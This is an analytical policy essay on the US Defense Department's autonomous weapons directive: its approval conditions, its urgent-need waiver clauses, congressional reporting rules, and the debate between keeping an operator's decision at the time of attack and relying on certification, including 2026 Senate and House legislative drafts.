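| Safety | The design minimizes failures and their consequences | Safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
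| Testing | Plans exist for verification, validation and realistic tests | Tests assess performance and reliability in realistic conditions, and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the department's ethical principles for AI | The use of AI will follow those principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the review |

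The 2012 edition set five conditions to be met before development and six before fielding. The 2023 edition added the conditions on AI principles and non-targets, and monitoring and reprogramming requirements to existing ones.

The empty cell is surprising because the officials check before development that the design will respect the commander's limits on time and area, but no condition specifically requires them to check before fielding that the finished weapon does so. A weapon whose design respects those limits can still exceed them in flight, and the officials would learn of this only through the general condition on testing. Another part of the directive still requires the weapon to be built to respect its limits.

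The testing condition also sets no level of reliability that the weapon must reach. It requires only that tests assess reliability. Suppose the valley weapon attacks the wrong object on 3% of realistic missions. Once testers have measured that rate properly, they have met this part of the condition, and the three officials must decide whether 3% is acceptable. The directive requires the department to establish minimum thresholds, which Scharre expected to help with this decision.

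### How the two waiver clauses differ

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive allowed the Deputy Secretary to waive the section containing these conditions, "with the exception of the requirement for a legal review", if there was an "urgent military operational need". The 2023 directive no longer makes that exception. Its Paragraph 4.2 allows the Deputy Secretary to waive "the requirements in this section and Paragraph 1.2.c", the general rule that requires the two approvals, in cases of "urgent military need".

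Under the rules in force since 2023, the United States must still conduct a legal review before fielding an autonomous weapon, even one it needs urgently. The services' duty to have lawyers review these weapons comes from paragraph 2.9.c and from the separate directives on acquisition and the law of war, and the waiver does not cover any of these provisions. The 2023 text also describes the senior approvals as "supplementary" to other policies, so waiving them leaves those policies in force.

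The change does have a smaller effect: Army lawyers could review an urgent munition without the department's General Counsel taking part, unless someone raised it as a significant legal issue. The waived conditions require a preliminary legal review before formal development, as well as coordination with the General Counsel. The General Counsel also coordinates on legal reviews of weapons submitted for senior approval, but a service with a waiver does not have to submit the weapon. The 2012 exception kept the requirement to coordinate with the General Counsel.

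The department does not appear to have explained the deletion. Its drafters may have thought the phrase was redundant, and they may have thought the same of the deleted sentence on lost communications. But restoring the ten words would do no harm and would prevent a serious misreading.

The 2012 clause waived only the section listing the conditions, but a separate paragraph of the main policy also required the three approvals. A strict lawyer could have argued that an urgent weapon still needed three signatures, with only the legal condition to guide the approvers. The 2023 clause closed this gap by naming paragraph 1.2.c.

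The waiver clause does not mention the duty in Paragraph 2.12.c, which requires combatant commanders to make sure that nobody uses a weapon outside the exemptions "without specific approval in accordance with Paragraph 1.2.c". A waiver presumably counts as enough approval, but a careful Deputy Secretary would say so in the waiver.

### Does only the legal review remain?

People often summarize the waiver as removing everything except the legal review. That is accurate for the 2012 checklist, where a waiver left only two of the eleven conditions in force, both on legal review.

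The summary never covered every duty in the directive. The main policy in the 2012 edition already required designs that allow human judgment. One enclosure required verification, validation and realistic testing, and another required the services to train operators and design weapons to minimize failures. None of these duties was in the section that the Deputy Secretary could waive. The 2023 edition has equivalent duties in paragraphs 1.2.a and 2.9 and in Section 3, where the testing rules apply "regardless of the acquisition pathway". The summary therefore both understates and overstates the effect of a waiver under the 2023 edition. A full waiver removes the whole checklist, including its legal items, but almost every duty that the checklist refers to still binds the service.

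Only the condition on risks to non-targets has no close counterpart elsewhere. The general duty to minimize failures covers part of it, because unintended engagements include unacceptable collateral damage. But under a waiver, nobody has to check before development whether the design and the planned manner of use together take account of people near a target.

The waiver mainly removes a check by officials outside the service that wants the weapon. The service must still train its crews, but it alone certifies that the training was good enough. Before the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, the Army had test evidence of the system's errors, but that evidence never reached the crews. In the fielding review, officials check whether operators and commanders have used training that explains a weapon's limitations. That kind of check might have exposed the gap in what the Patriot crews knew.

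Recent evidence suggests that outside checks are needed. In October 2026, GAO published a survey of ten officials from ten different Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's guidelines on responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once units were using it.

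Ten answers are a small sample, some projects were at an early stage, and NPR does not report whether any of them was an autonomous weapon. The guidelines also come from a nonbinding 2021 memo. Still, a fielding review would require the service to have monitoring in place, and an official who answered "don't know" would have to find out. The division that helps manage education on the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, so a rushed program may get little help from it.

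### One urgent munition by three routes

Suppose that during a war the enemy brings in new mobile radars and starts shooting down American aircraft. The regional commander wants 200 valley weapons in ten weeks. Engineers have to redesign the receiver for the new radars, so the department treats the work as formal development. The Army, which is buying the weapon, has time for 20 realistic test missions.

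| Step | Normal route, 2023 edition | 2012 waiver | 2023 waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to skip the senior review | None | Deputy Secretary, at the request of the three approving officials | Deputy Secretary, at the request of any one of four officials |
| Approval before development | Three officials verify seven conditions | None, though the legal condition stands | None |
| Preliminary legal review | Required, in coordination with the General Counsel | Required, in coordination with the General Counsel | No longer a separate step |
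| Design | Must allow human judgment and respect limits on time and area. Officials check | Must allow human judgment and respect limits on time. No senior check | Must allow human judgment and respect limits on time and area. No senior check |
| Verification, validation and testing | Required. Officials check that tests were realistic | Required. No senior check | Required. No senior check |
| Training and procedures | Required. The Army certifies operators and officials check | Required. The Army certifies operators | Required. The Army certifies operators |
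| Full legal review | Required, in coordination with the General Counsel | Required, in coordination with the General Counsel | Required. The General Counsel may not take part |
| Approval before fielding | Three officials verify seven conditions | None, though the legal condition stands | None |

If all 20 missions go well, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, by the earlier calculation. On the normal route, three officials would consider the test results before the weapon was fielded. They could refuse, ask for more flights, or approve the weapon only for areas with few civilian transmitters. Under either waiver, the Army could decide for itself that 20 flights were rigorous enough. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would give an outside opinion only if the weapon was on the office's oversight list.

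The Deputy Secretary could ask for the test results before signing, but neither edition requires it. If the Army requests the waiver at the start of the ten weeks, there will be no results yet.

### Who can ask, and how long a waiver lasts

A combatant commander or the head of a service cannot apply for a waiver directly, but must persuade one of the four officials named in paragraph 4.2 to request it. These are the vice chairman and the three under secretaries involved in the approvals. The 2012 clause joined its three requesters with "and", which could mean that they had to ask together or that each could ask separately. The 2023 clause uses "or", so any one of the four can ask alone. An under secretary could request a waiver because a colleague was about to refuse approval. The under secretary for research and engineering could ask to skip the fielding approval, in which that office has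 no vote. The clause does not require anyone to consult the General Counsel or the test director.

Neither edition defines urgent need. The 2012 phrase was close to "urgent operational need", an established Pentagon term for a shortage that a commander reports because it endangers a current or looming operation. The 2023 edition dropped the word "operational", perhaps only for style, but the shorter phrase would more easily cover a stockpile for a war that might come in three years.

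The clause sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require written reasons, conditions on use or a later review. Other government rules on exceptions are stricter. The White House memorandum that ordered the update of the directive also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies. Agencies may make exceptions, but none can last more than a year, and agency heads must report each one in writing within 30 days. The Pentagon's 2019 instruction on urgent acquisition calls for an analysis, within a year of fielding, of whether to keep the equipment, make it a permanent program or dispose of it.

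The directive's rules on modifications do set one limit. If the three officials have never approved a weapon, a modified autonomous version of it needs senior review unless it fits an exemption. The Army could therefore need a new waiver when it changes the valley weapon's software, unless the Deputy Secretary wrote the original waiver to cover later versions. For a munition with frequent updates, the Army could need a new waiver within weeks. The directive does not make clear how large a change must be to count as a modification.

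A Deputy Secretary can choose to limit a waiver. A waiver for the valley weapon could cover 200 munitions in one region for six months and require the Army to submit the weapon for the normal review in the meantime. It could also waive only the approval before development and keep the one before fielding. Any edition issued under the June 2026 order could make such limits compulsory, but no new waiver clause is public.

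### Urgent acquisition law can reduce the testing

The directive's waiver leaves the testing duties in place, but a separate law can reduce them. Congress created a procedure for urgent purchases in 2002, now section 3601 of title 10 of the US Code. It applies, for example, when the Secretary of Defense determines in writing that troops are likely to die for lack of some equipment. A designated senior official may then waive rules on research, development, test and evaluation that would slow the purchase.

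The 2002 act still required an operational assessment under procedures from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and anyone deciding whether to deploy the equipment had to be told about its deficiencies. But the procedures could not make a deficiency the determining factor, so an official could deploy the valley weapon even after reading that it sometimes attacks weather radars.

Choosing a fast acquisition route does not reduce the testing that the directive requires unless someone also uses the statutory power to waive it. That power probably extends to the directive's testing rules, since a department policy cannot override a statute. If officials used both waivers for one munition, the claim that only the legal review remains would be much closer to true, although the duties on design and training would still apply. Using both would take two decisions under two sets of rules,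 and neither clause requires the official who signs one waiver to know about the other.

### The public record of reviews and waivers

Public statements about the senior review have been rare. The first three below come from Human Rights Watch (2023) and the last from DefenseScoop (2023).

- In March 2019 Breaking Defense quoted a department spokesperson as saying that no weapon had yet "been required to undergo the Senior Review".
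- In November 2022 the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, updated a report that knew of no weapon that had gone through the review.
- On January 30, 2023 a Pentagon official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons.
- In September 2023 a spokesperson gave the same answer by email, adding that the department was always evaluating which reviews potential systems needed.

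The 2019 statement has several possible explanations. The research service offered the simplest, that the United States was not known to be developing weapons of this kind. The military services may also have kept their designs within the exemptions. Or a weapon may have received a waiver, so that it was not required to undergo the review. The public statements do not rule out a waiver, though none issued under either edition appears to be public.

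Program staff may also have failed to consider whether a weapon needed a review. Scharre writes that the acquisition process had "no box to check" for the directive before 2023. Staff now have to document why a weapon is exempt, so the department's records since 2023 should be better.

Congress has since added several reporting requirements. The fiscal 2024 defense act requires the department to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so they should learn of a new edition even if the public does not. The fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days of issuing a waiver.

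That notice can arrive after the weapon has been used. If the Deputy Secretary signs a waiver at the start of the ten-week program, Congress will hear of it before any valley weapon reaches a unit, but if the munitions are already in the launchers when the Deputy Secretary signs, units could fire them for a month before Congress hears. Congress also can't veto the waiver, although a committee that objects can ask questions or restrict money. The requirement applies to waivers of the directive, so Congress might not learn that another official had reduced the testing under acquisition law.

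### The case for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the general argument for speed in a January 2026 speech. According to NPR, he called it unacceptable that staffing and committee work took months and years, and argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". In a June 2026 memorandum, the White House similarly blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI while competitors moved ahead. In *Winning by the Rules*, an article on improving weapon reviews, Wood and Hamilton (2026) treat it as a familiar lesson from Ukraine that battlefield technology changes faster than armed forces do.

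A reviewer who delays a useful weapon can also cause deaths, though these are harder to trace to a decision. In February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 armored trucks built to withstand roadside bombs. The Pentagon did not make such trucks its top purchasing priority until May 2007, and troops died in weaker vehicles in the meantime.

The senior review may also discourage people from proposing a weapon at all. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the review's scope and purpose were unclear before 2023. Some leaders in the department treated it as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous weapons. A waiver might help a little, because program managers would know there was a way around the review in a crisis. But clearer rules, a main aim of the 2023 edition, would help every program, including those with no emergency.

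### The critics' case

Human Rights Watch calls the waiver one of the "significant loopholes" that the 2023 edition kept from 2012. It wants the department to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. Its most serious concern is about weapons that target people. The directive allows them after senior review, and in an urgent case the Deputy Secretary can waive that review. The waiver clause applies equally to munitions that target radars and those that target soldiers, although soldiers can surrender. An exception to the waiver for weapons that target people would address much of this concern while leaving the valley weapon eligible.

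Urgent programs also have less time for testing and training, which makes faults more likely, so they need an outside check more than ordinary programs do. In his June letter about the risks of hasty fielding, Gallego (2026) asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon organization for autonomous systems, had staff dedicated to analyzing civilian harm during development, testing and fielding. Under a waiver, such staff might be the only people with a duty to raise concerns about civilian harm.

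The Deputy Secretary may not be a neutral judge either, because the directive allows the same person to promote a program and to excuse its weapons from review. Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 directive as Deputy Secretary, and seven months later she announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) described the pressure the program could put on decisions about lethal autonomous weapons. There is no public evidence that Hicks waived a review for Replicator.

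### When skipping the review saves lives

The two cases can be compared with a simple calculation. Suppose the review delays a weapon by *d* weeks, and each week without the weapon costs *s* lives on average. Suppose also that the review has a probability *q* of catching a fault that would otherwise kill *L* people before anyone noticed. Skipping the review saves lives on average if:

*d* × *s* > *q* × *L*

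Suppose, using invented figures, that each week of delay leads to two deaths, and that a review has a 10% chance of catching a fault that would kill 30 people. The review would save an average of 0.1 × 30 = 3 lives, so skipping it saves lives if the delay is longer than a week and a half. A six-week delay would lead to 12 deaths, which strongly favors a waiver. A three-day delay would lead to about one, so the department should carry out the review. If the rush raises the chance of such a fault to 40%, the review would save an average of 12 lives, and skipping even a six-week review would only break even.

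The best option may be to field the weapon and review it at the same time. Suppose the fault kills one person a week for 30 weeks. A six-week review that starts on the day of fielding would catch it after six deaths. At the original 10% chance, the expected loss is 0.6 lives, compared with 3 for a waiver with no later review and 12 for waiting. This works only if the harm builds up gradually. The review would come too late if the fault destroyed a full airliner in the first week, or if an ally closed its bases after one accident.

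No senior review is publicly known, so neither supporters of speed nor critics have much evidence about how long one takes or how often it finds a fault. Without naming any weapon, the department could publish the average length of its reviews and how often officials demanded changes. It could also set a deadline for urgent cases. If the three officials had to decide within a week, waiting for them would rarely cause more deaths than it prevented.

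### The counter-drone guidance of November 2026

The department can also speed up approvals without waiving anything. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reported on a memo of September 28 about weapons that stop drones over American bases and other domestic sites. Hegseth told reviewers to treat delays in handling requests as operational risks. Some of his other instructions would save time without removing a check:

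- A task force keeps a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures, so reviewers need not start from nothing.
- One department-wide process is to cut the time for approving a system's use on military networks from months to days or weeks, but only for tested and validated systems.

Hegseth's corrected counter-drone guidance, dated November 5, tells officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

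This log leaves every rule in force and needs no special decision, whereas a waiver requires the Deputy Secretary to take responsibility for one weapon, and Congress receives notice. But the log puts pressure on reviewers each time they hesitate. A reviewer who refuses an unsafe weapon gets an entry, and so does one who is merely slow. Vincent mentions no matching entry for an approval that goes badly. Recording the harm caused by delay is sensible, since the calculation above depends on it, but a log that leaves out bad approvals will push reviewers toward approving unsafe weapons.

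Many counter-drone weapons never needed senior review. Jammers are usually exempt, and so are supervised weapons that protect staffed bases from sudden or massed attacks. It is less clear whether the exemption covers weapons used against a drone that only watches a base, though such surveillance is one of the fears behind the guidance. The drone is not obviously making a "time-critical or saturation" attack, so a gun that finds and destroys it without a further human decision might need the three officials' approval. The accounts of the guidance mention no change to that requirement.

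This guidance also still requires legal review. Components must send their completed reviews to the Office of the General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser, so the Pentagon's top lawyers see them, which the 2023 waiver does not guarantee. But the corrected copy also omits a line about coordinating "a fielding review" with the help of a deputy general counsel. The only explanation, given in a footnote, is that the new version removes references to that post. Other rules may still require the fielding review, but an officer working from the memo alone would no longer see it mentioned.

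## Whether design and testing can replace an operator's decision

A weapon can pass its tests and legal review, receive senior approval, and then attack a target that no person chose. Some governments and engineers think the decisions made during design, testing and approval can control that attack at least as well as an operator could. Their opponents think no amount of preparation can replace a person's decision about the specific target. The disagreement is different for a warship's automatic defense against incoming missiles than for an armed drone that searches a town for enemy fighters.

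### Control spread over a weapon's life

In 2018 the United Kingdom gave the UN talks a working paper, *Human Machine Touchpoints*, on the points at which people influence a weapon. These run from research and testing, through training and operational planning, to the weapon's use and the assessment afterwards. The UK argued that governments should look for human control at all these points, not only at the end. In 2019 Australia described its "system of control", the layers of law, design, testing, legal review, training, rules of engagement and targeting procedure that its forces apply to weapons generally. It argued that the same layers could govern autonomous weapons.

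Neither paper measures how well its procedures work, but the argument for them is good. A designer has months to think, can consult other people and can test the same situation a thousand times. A software correction also reaches every copy of the weapon, while an operator's good decision spares one target.

Several imperfect checks can also catch more faults together than one good operator. If four checks each catch 70% of dangerous faults, independently of one another, 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, of the faults get past all four. An operator who catches 90% would let through 10%. But this calculation depends on the checks being independent. Patriot's developers and operators each relied on the other to prevent mistakes, so the two layers gave little more protection than one.

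### What Cummings would have certified

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, goes further than either government. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues that states should demand "meaningful human certification" instead of "meaningful human control", which she considers ill-defined and possibly a distraction. "Meaningful human control" could describe someone who launches a missile from 4,000 miles away, or someone who watches it until impact and can abort, and she doubts that either person adds much.

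Her evidence comes from two disasters in which people made the decisions. In April 1994 American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Someone on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the colleague on that plane who was talking to the fighters did not know. One investigation counted 130 human errors. In May 1999 the US Air Force bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The satellite guidance worked, but the coordinates were wrong because of faulty maps and a poor review.

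Cummings would have people certify two things:

- A decision-maker, usually a senior one, certifies that a target is legitimate and under what conditions.
- The manufacturer and the armed forces certify that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people would in similar circumstances. It must also respond to unexpected events, respect the rules of engagement and resist hacking.

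One proposal would have the weapon certified to international standards, which have not yet been written. It would also end the American practice of indemnifying manufacturers against battlefield accidents, which would give companies a reason to take their certificates seriously.

She prefers certification because people overlook information under time pressure, and even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and act. She thinks armed forces would be obliged to use a certified weapon if it made fewer mistakes than people. Such a weapon might detect a child in the last seconds of an attack and divert, which no remote operator could do in time.

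Cummings thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets her standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. She wanted people to stay in charge for moving targets because image recognition in 2019 failed on ordinary vehicles in unusual positions, such as a bus on its side. Recognition has improved greatly since then, but no public trial appears to show a weapon identifying targets in a town better than people do.

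The Tomahawk is weaker evidence than she suggests. A person chooses its target, which makes it semi-autonomous under the US directive, so its accuracy does not show how well a machine selects targets. The embassy bombing also counts partly against her argument, because the mistake happened at the stage she trusts most, when people had time and maps. That July, the director of the CIA told Congress that an intelligence officer had questioned the target before the strike but had failed to stop it.

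Showing that a weapon meets Cummings's standard would also take many tests. If people misidentify 2% of targets and the weapon misidentifies 1%, testers would need about 1,800 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of passing a weapon that is no better than people. Cummings compares the weapon with people doing the job themselves, but many of her opponents would compare it with the same weapon under a person's supervision. A weapon could do better than a tired pilot and still do worse than it would with a person supervising it.

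### The case for a decision at the time of the attack

Her opponents accept that people make mistakes, but they argue that some facts can be known only just before the attack, and that someone has to know them.

According to the ICRC's 2021 position, the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. The designer knows even less. An engineer might define a target as a person carrying a rifle, but in a town that could be a soldier, a policeman, a shopkeeper guarding his stock or a soldier about to surrender. The ICRC would therefore ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, as well as those used against people. It would limit the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale, and require supervision. Its August 2026 proposals kept the ban on targeting people.

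The campaign groups Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots add the moral argument that anyone deciding to kill must consider the particular person who will die. An official who approves a class of targets months earlier has not considered that person, and a machine that matches the person to a profile treats them as data. On this view, a lower error rate would not remove the wrong, which is present even when the weapon hits a lawful target.

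Defenders can fairly reply that artillery crews have always killed people they never see, which shows that existing law does not require a separate decision about every person. But a commander who orders artillery fire picks a place and a time using current information. When a weapon searches for targets, its sensor determines both later. The difference shrinks as the search gets shorter and the area smaller, so a drone that searches one trench for two minutes is much closer to artillery than one that searches a town all afternoon.

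#### Amoroso and Tamburrini's graded model

Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, think it is a mistake to apply one rule of human control to every weapon. In papers published from 2019 onward, they describe three purposes of human control. A person should be able to stop a malfunction from causing a disaster, should be accountable for the attack, and should make the moral decision when lives are at stake.

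Their scale of control has five levels. The top four are the arrangements that Boulanin and colleagues adapted, which range from deliberating about each target to only being able to cancel an attack. At the fifth and lowest level, nobody is involved after activation. The required level depends on the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works. The default is one of the top two levels, where the operator picks the target, but states may agree on exceptions. The clearest exception is for defensive systems that fire only at objects, where it may be enough that an operator can cancel the attack. A ship's missile defense would qualify, but an operator would have to choose each target for the drone in the town.

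The directive also sets different requirements for different weapons, since it exempts supervised weapons used for local defense from senior review. But it varies how much approval a weapon needs, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini vary what the operator must do. Under the directive, the US military could therefore let the drone search the town alone if enough officials approved.

The model leaves negotiators to decide which systems count as defensive and as aimed only at objects. A crewed aircraft diving toward a ship is as hard to classify under the model as under the directive's exemption.

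### How predictable the setting is

Earlier checks can catch only the errors that somebody could foresee. Write *u* for the share of dangerous errors that arise from circumstances nobody could anticipate. If the four checks above catch none of these, the share of all errors that gets through is:

*u* + (1 − *u*) × 0.0081

The figures below are invented. They assume that the ship's operator, who has only seconds to decide, catches 10% of errors and the drone's operator catches 60%, and that these rates also apply to the errors that earlier checks miss.

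| Setting | Unforeseeable share | Errors left by earlier checks alone | Errors left by an operator alone | Errors left by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship in open ocean | 1% | 1.8% | 90% | 1.6% |
| Drone in a town | 40% | 40% | 40% | 16% |

On the ship, design provides nearly all the control. In the town, neither design nor an operator's decision is good enough alone, and even together they miss about one error in six.

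The dispute is over the size of *u*, which nobody can measure directly. Over open ocean, few kinds of objects fly low and fast straight at a warship, and testers can launch most of them at a target ship. In the town, people change sides, pick up weapons, put them down and stand next to each other. More testing would help designers foresee some of these cases, as Cummings hopes, but the enemy would be looking for others they had not foreseen.

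How predictable an autonomous weapon is depends on the setting as much as on the weapon. A drone that targets only tanks in a town civilians have left is easier to predict than one that targets people in a crowded market. Similarly, a ship's automatic weapons are harder to predict in a busy strait, where airliners and friendly jets fly overhead. The captain's decision to switch off the automatic mode before entering the strait may be the most useful one anyone aboard makes.

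### What an operator can add in the time available

A missile that comes over the horizon 27 kilometers from a ship at 900 meters a second will arrive in 30 seconds. The ship has to detect it, track it and fire in less time than that. During the half-second that Cummings allows for human reaction, the missile travels 450 meters.

An operator in a hurry will also stop some attacks that should go ahead. In this example, the ship's operator wrongly stops 2% of correct attacks and the drone's operator 5%. The other rates are the same as before, and the system is wrong in 1% of its proposed attacks at sea and 10% in the town.

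| Out of 1,000 proposed attacks | Ship | Drone in a town |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful attacks proposed | 10 | 100 |
| Wrongful attacks the operator stops | 1 | 60 |
| Correct attacks the operator stops by mistake | 20 | 45 |
| Likely cost of a mistaken stop | A missile may hit the ship | A fighter may escape |

By these numbers, the ship is safer if nobody judges individual shots. The record of people judging them is also discouraging. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The Navy's investigation found that the crew believed the plane was descending toward them, although the ship's own system recorded it climbing.

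The ship's operator can still be useful, because a person who has no time to judge one shot may have time to stop later ones. The watch officer on the USS Gettysburg had almost five minutes to order the crew to hold fire.

In the town, much of the time pressure is a design choice. The drone is not defending itself, so it can circle while an operator looks again, asks the local unit or waits for someone to leave. Cummings is right that drone operators still have biases and too much information, and many will accept what the machine proposes. One person supervising ten drones would catch far fewer than 60% of the errors. These are reasons to give the operator fewer drones and more time, but they do not show that relying on a certificate issued the year before would have worked better.

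The operator also needs a radio link. If the enemy jams it, Amoroso and Tamburrini's default would require the drone to break off its attack. An armed force that expects jamming everywhere would see this requirement as giving up the weapon. This is probably the strongest practical objection to their model in a war like Ukraine's.

### Who answers for a foreseeable error

Suppose trials show that the drone mistakes a person carrying a long tool for an armed fighter once in 100 encounters. Officials approve it anyway, and it kills a farmer. The state is responsible under international law for what its forces do, whoever made the mistake. It is much harder to hold an individual responsible, because war crimes generally require intent, or in some courts recklessness, and nobody intended to kill a farmer.

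Human Rights Watch argued in its 2015 report *Mind the Gap* that programmers, manufacturers and commanders would all probably escape liability. American manufacturers have a further defense under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision. A contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A company that sells a recognition system trained on data might have trouble showing that precise specifications existed. Cummings and the campaigners both object to protecting manufacturers from liability.

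Cummings thinks certification makes the line of accountability clear, but neither certification nor direct human control guarantees that someone will be held accountable for deaths. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others over decisions made before the embassy bombing, but none faced trial. In the Black Hawk case, where people controlled the weapons directly, the only person court-martialed was an officer on the radar plane, and the court acquitted him.

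Putting an operator in the loop can even shift blame to the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. An officer with four seconds to cancel a shot fits that description. The ship's captain is a better person to hold responsible, because the captain knew what was flying nearby and decided to turn on the automatic mode.

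An approval that states the accepted error rate and the conditions of use would help determine who is responsible for the drone's errors. If the rate was 1% and the drone performed as expected, the officials who accepted that rate should have to defend it. If the commander sent the drone somewhere the approval excluded, or the company hid bad results, responsibility shifts to whichever of them did so. The directive does not require the approving officials to record a rate. Under an urgent-need waiver, there may be no senior approval to examine, only the Deputy Secretary's decision to waive it. A government that relies on certification in place of an operator's decision could therefore lose more through such a waiver than one that keeps an operator choosing targets.

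### How the Senate draft combined the two approaches

Two Senate bills from June 2026 roughly divide the subject between them. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, *S. 4682* (2026), would set requirements for human judgment in the use of force. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would set design and safety requirements, and it also covers semi-autonomous weapons.

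The Senate Armed Services Committee put both kinds of rule in its draft of the annual defense bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the Republican majority accepted the text, which mostly follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and includes large parts of a proposal by Senator Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The text repeats the directive's standard of appropriate human judgment and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly wanted his provision to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force.

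| Requirement in the June draft | Effect on a ship's missile defense | Effect on a drone searching a town |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision, with adequate monitoring data | Little effect on single shots | Useful if the operator has a link and enough time |
| Means to intervene or terminate | Can stop a run of bad shots | Fails under jamming, unless the drone stops itself |
| Fail-safe that allows manual control | The crew can take over | Nobody can take over without a link |
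| Records of targeting data and logic | The ship keeps them | May be lost with the drone |
| Testing criteria, with a role for the Pentagon's test office | Testers can imitate most attacks | Testers cannot imitate a whole town |
| Repository of failures and near misses | Could reveal close calls with airliners | Depends on someone finding out whom the drone hit |

The first three rows keep an operator involved, and the last two support certification. The records serve both purposes, because investigators need them to learn whether the designer, the commander or the operator made the mistake.

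The combination is sensible, but the requirements, as the Arms Control Association describes them, do not specify how much time an operator must have or what the operator must be able to see. A drone with a cancel button and a two-second warning might comply. It is also unclear how a munition without a radio link could allow manual control after launch. The committee almost certainly did not mean to ban such weapons, since it also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The only thing it prohibited outright was letting these systems decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

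The House took a looser approach. Its draft would give the department a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorizing, supervising and terminating the use of force, according to a July comparison of the two drafts in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). This requirement addresses the farmer's case more directly than most of the Senate's list, though it doesn't cover anyone responsible for the design.

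The Senate version did not directly address the directive's waiver for urgent military need. Basumallik and colleagues thought this left unclear whether the waiver could remain in force alongside the new statutory standards. They suggested that Congress could write the directive into law while keeping some power to depart from it, and could make a detailed statute expire after a year or two so that legislators had to revisit it.

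### The negotiated bill of December 2026

The Senate never passed the committee's draft. On July 14 a motion to take it up received 50 votes in favor and 46 against, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). The House passed its own bill on July 22. In October the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, was still urging Congress to include guardrails on military AI (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

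The negotiated text of December 8 has not become law. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate both released versions that day. On December 9, Myers (2026) still called the bill a draft in *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law*.

It is unconfirmed whether the Senate's framework for autonomous weapons survived the negotiations. The committee's bill included AI sections on policy for autonomous weapons (section 1647) and human oversight of the use of force (section 1653), according to the contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee announced only that the negotiated text is a product of the two chambers' bills.

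The negotiated bill's opening titles, on procurement and on research and testing, contain some narrower provisions. The U.S. House of Representatives text has a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that defend against small drones, and another on "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed surface vessels. It also has a section on a test repository, but the heading does not mention incidents, so it may not be the repository that the committee proposed in June.

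Statutes therefore do not yet require supervision, means of intervention, fail-safes or targeting records, which have only been proposed. Existing laws mostly require the department to tell Congress what it has done. Under the fiscal 2026 act, for example, each notice of a waiver must be unclassified, but can have a classified annex. It must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long the department expects it to last. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the act does not require a second notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected.
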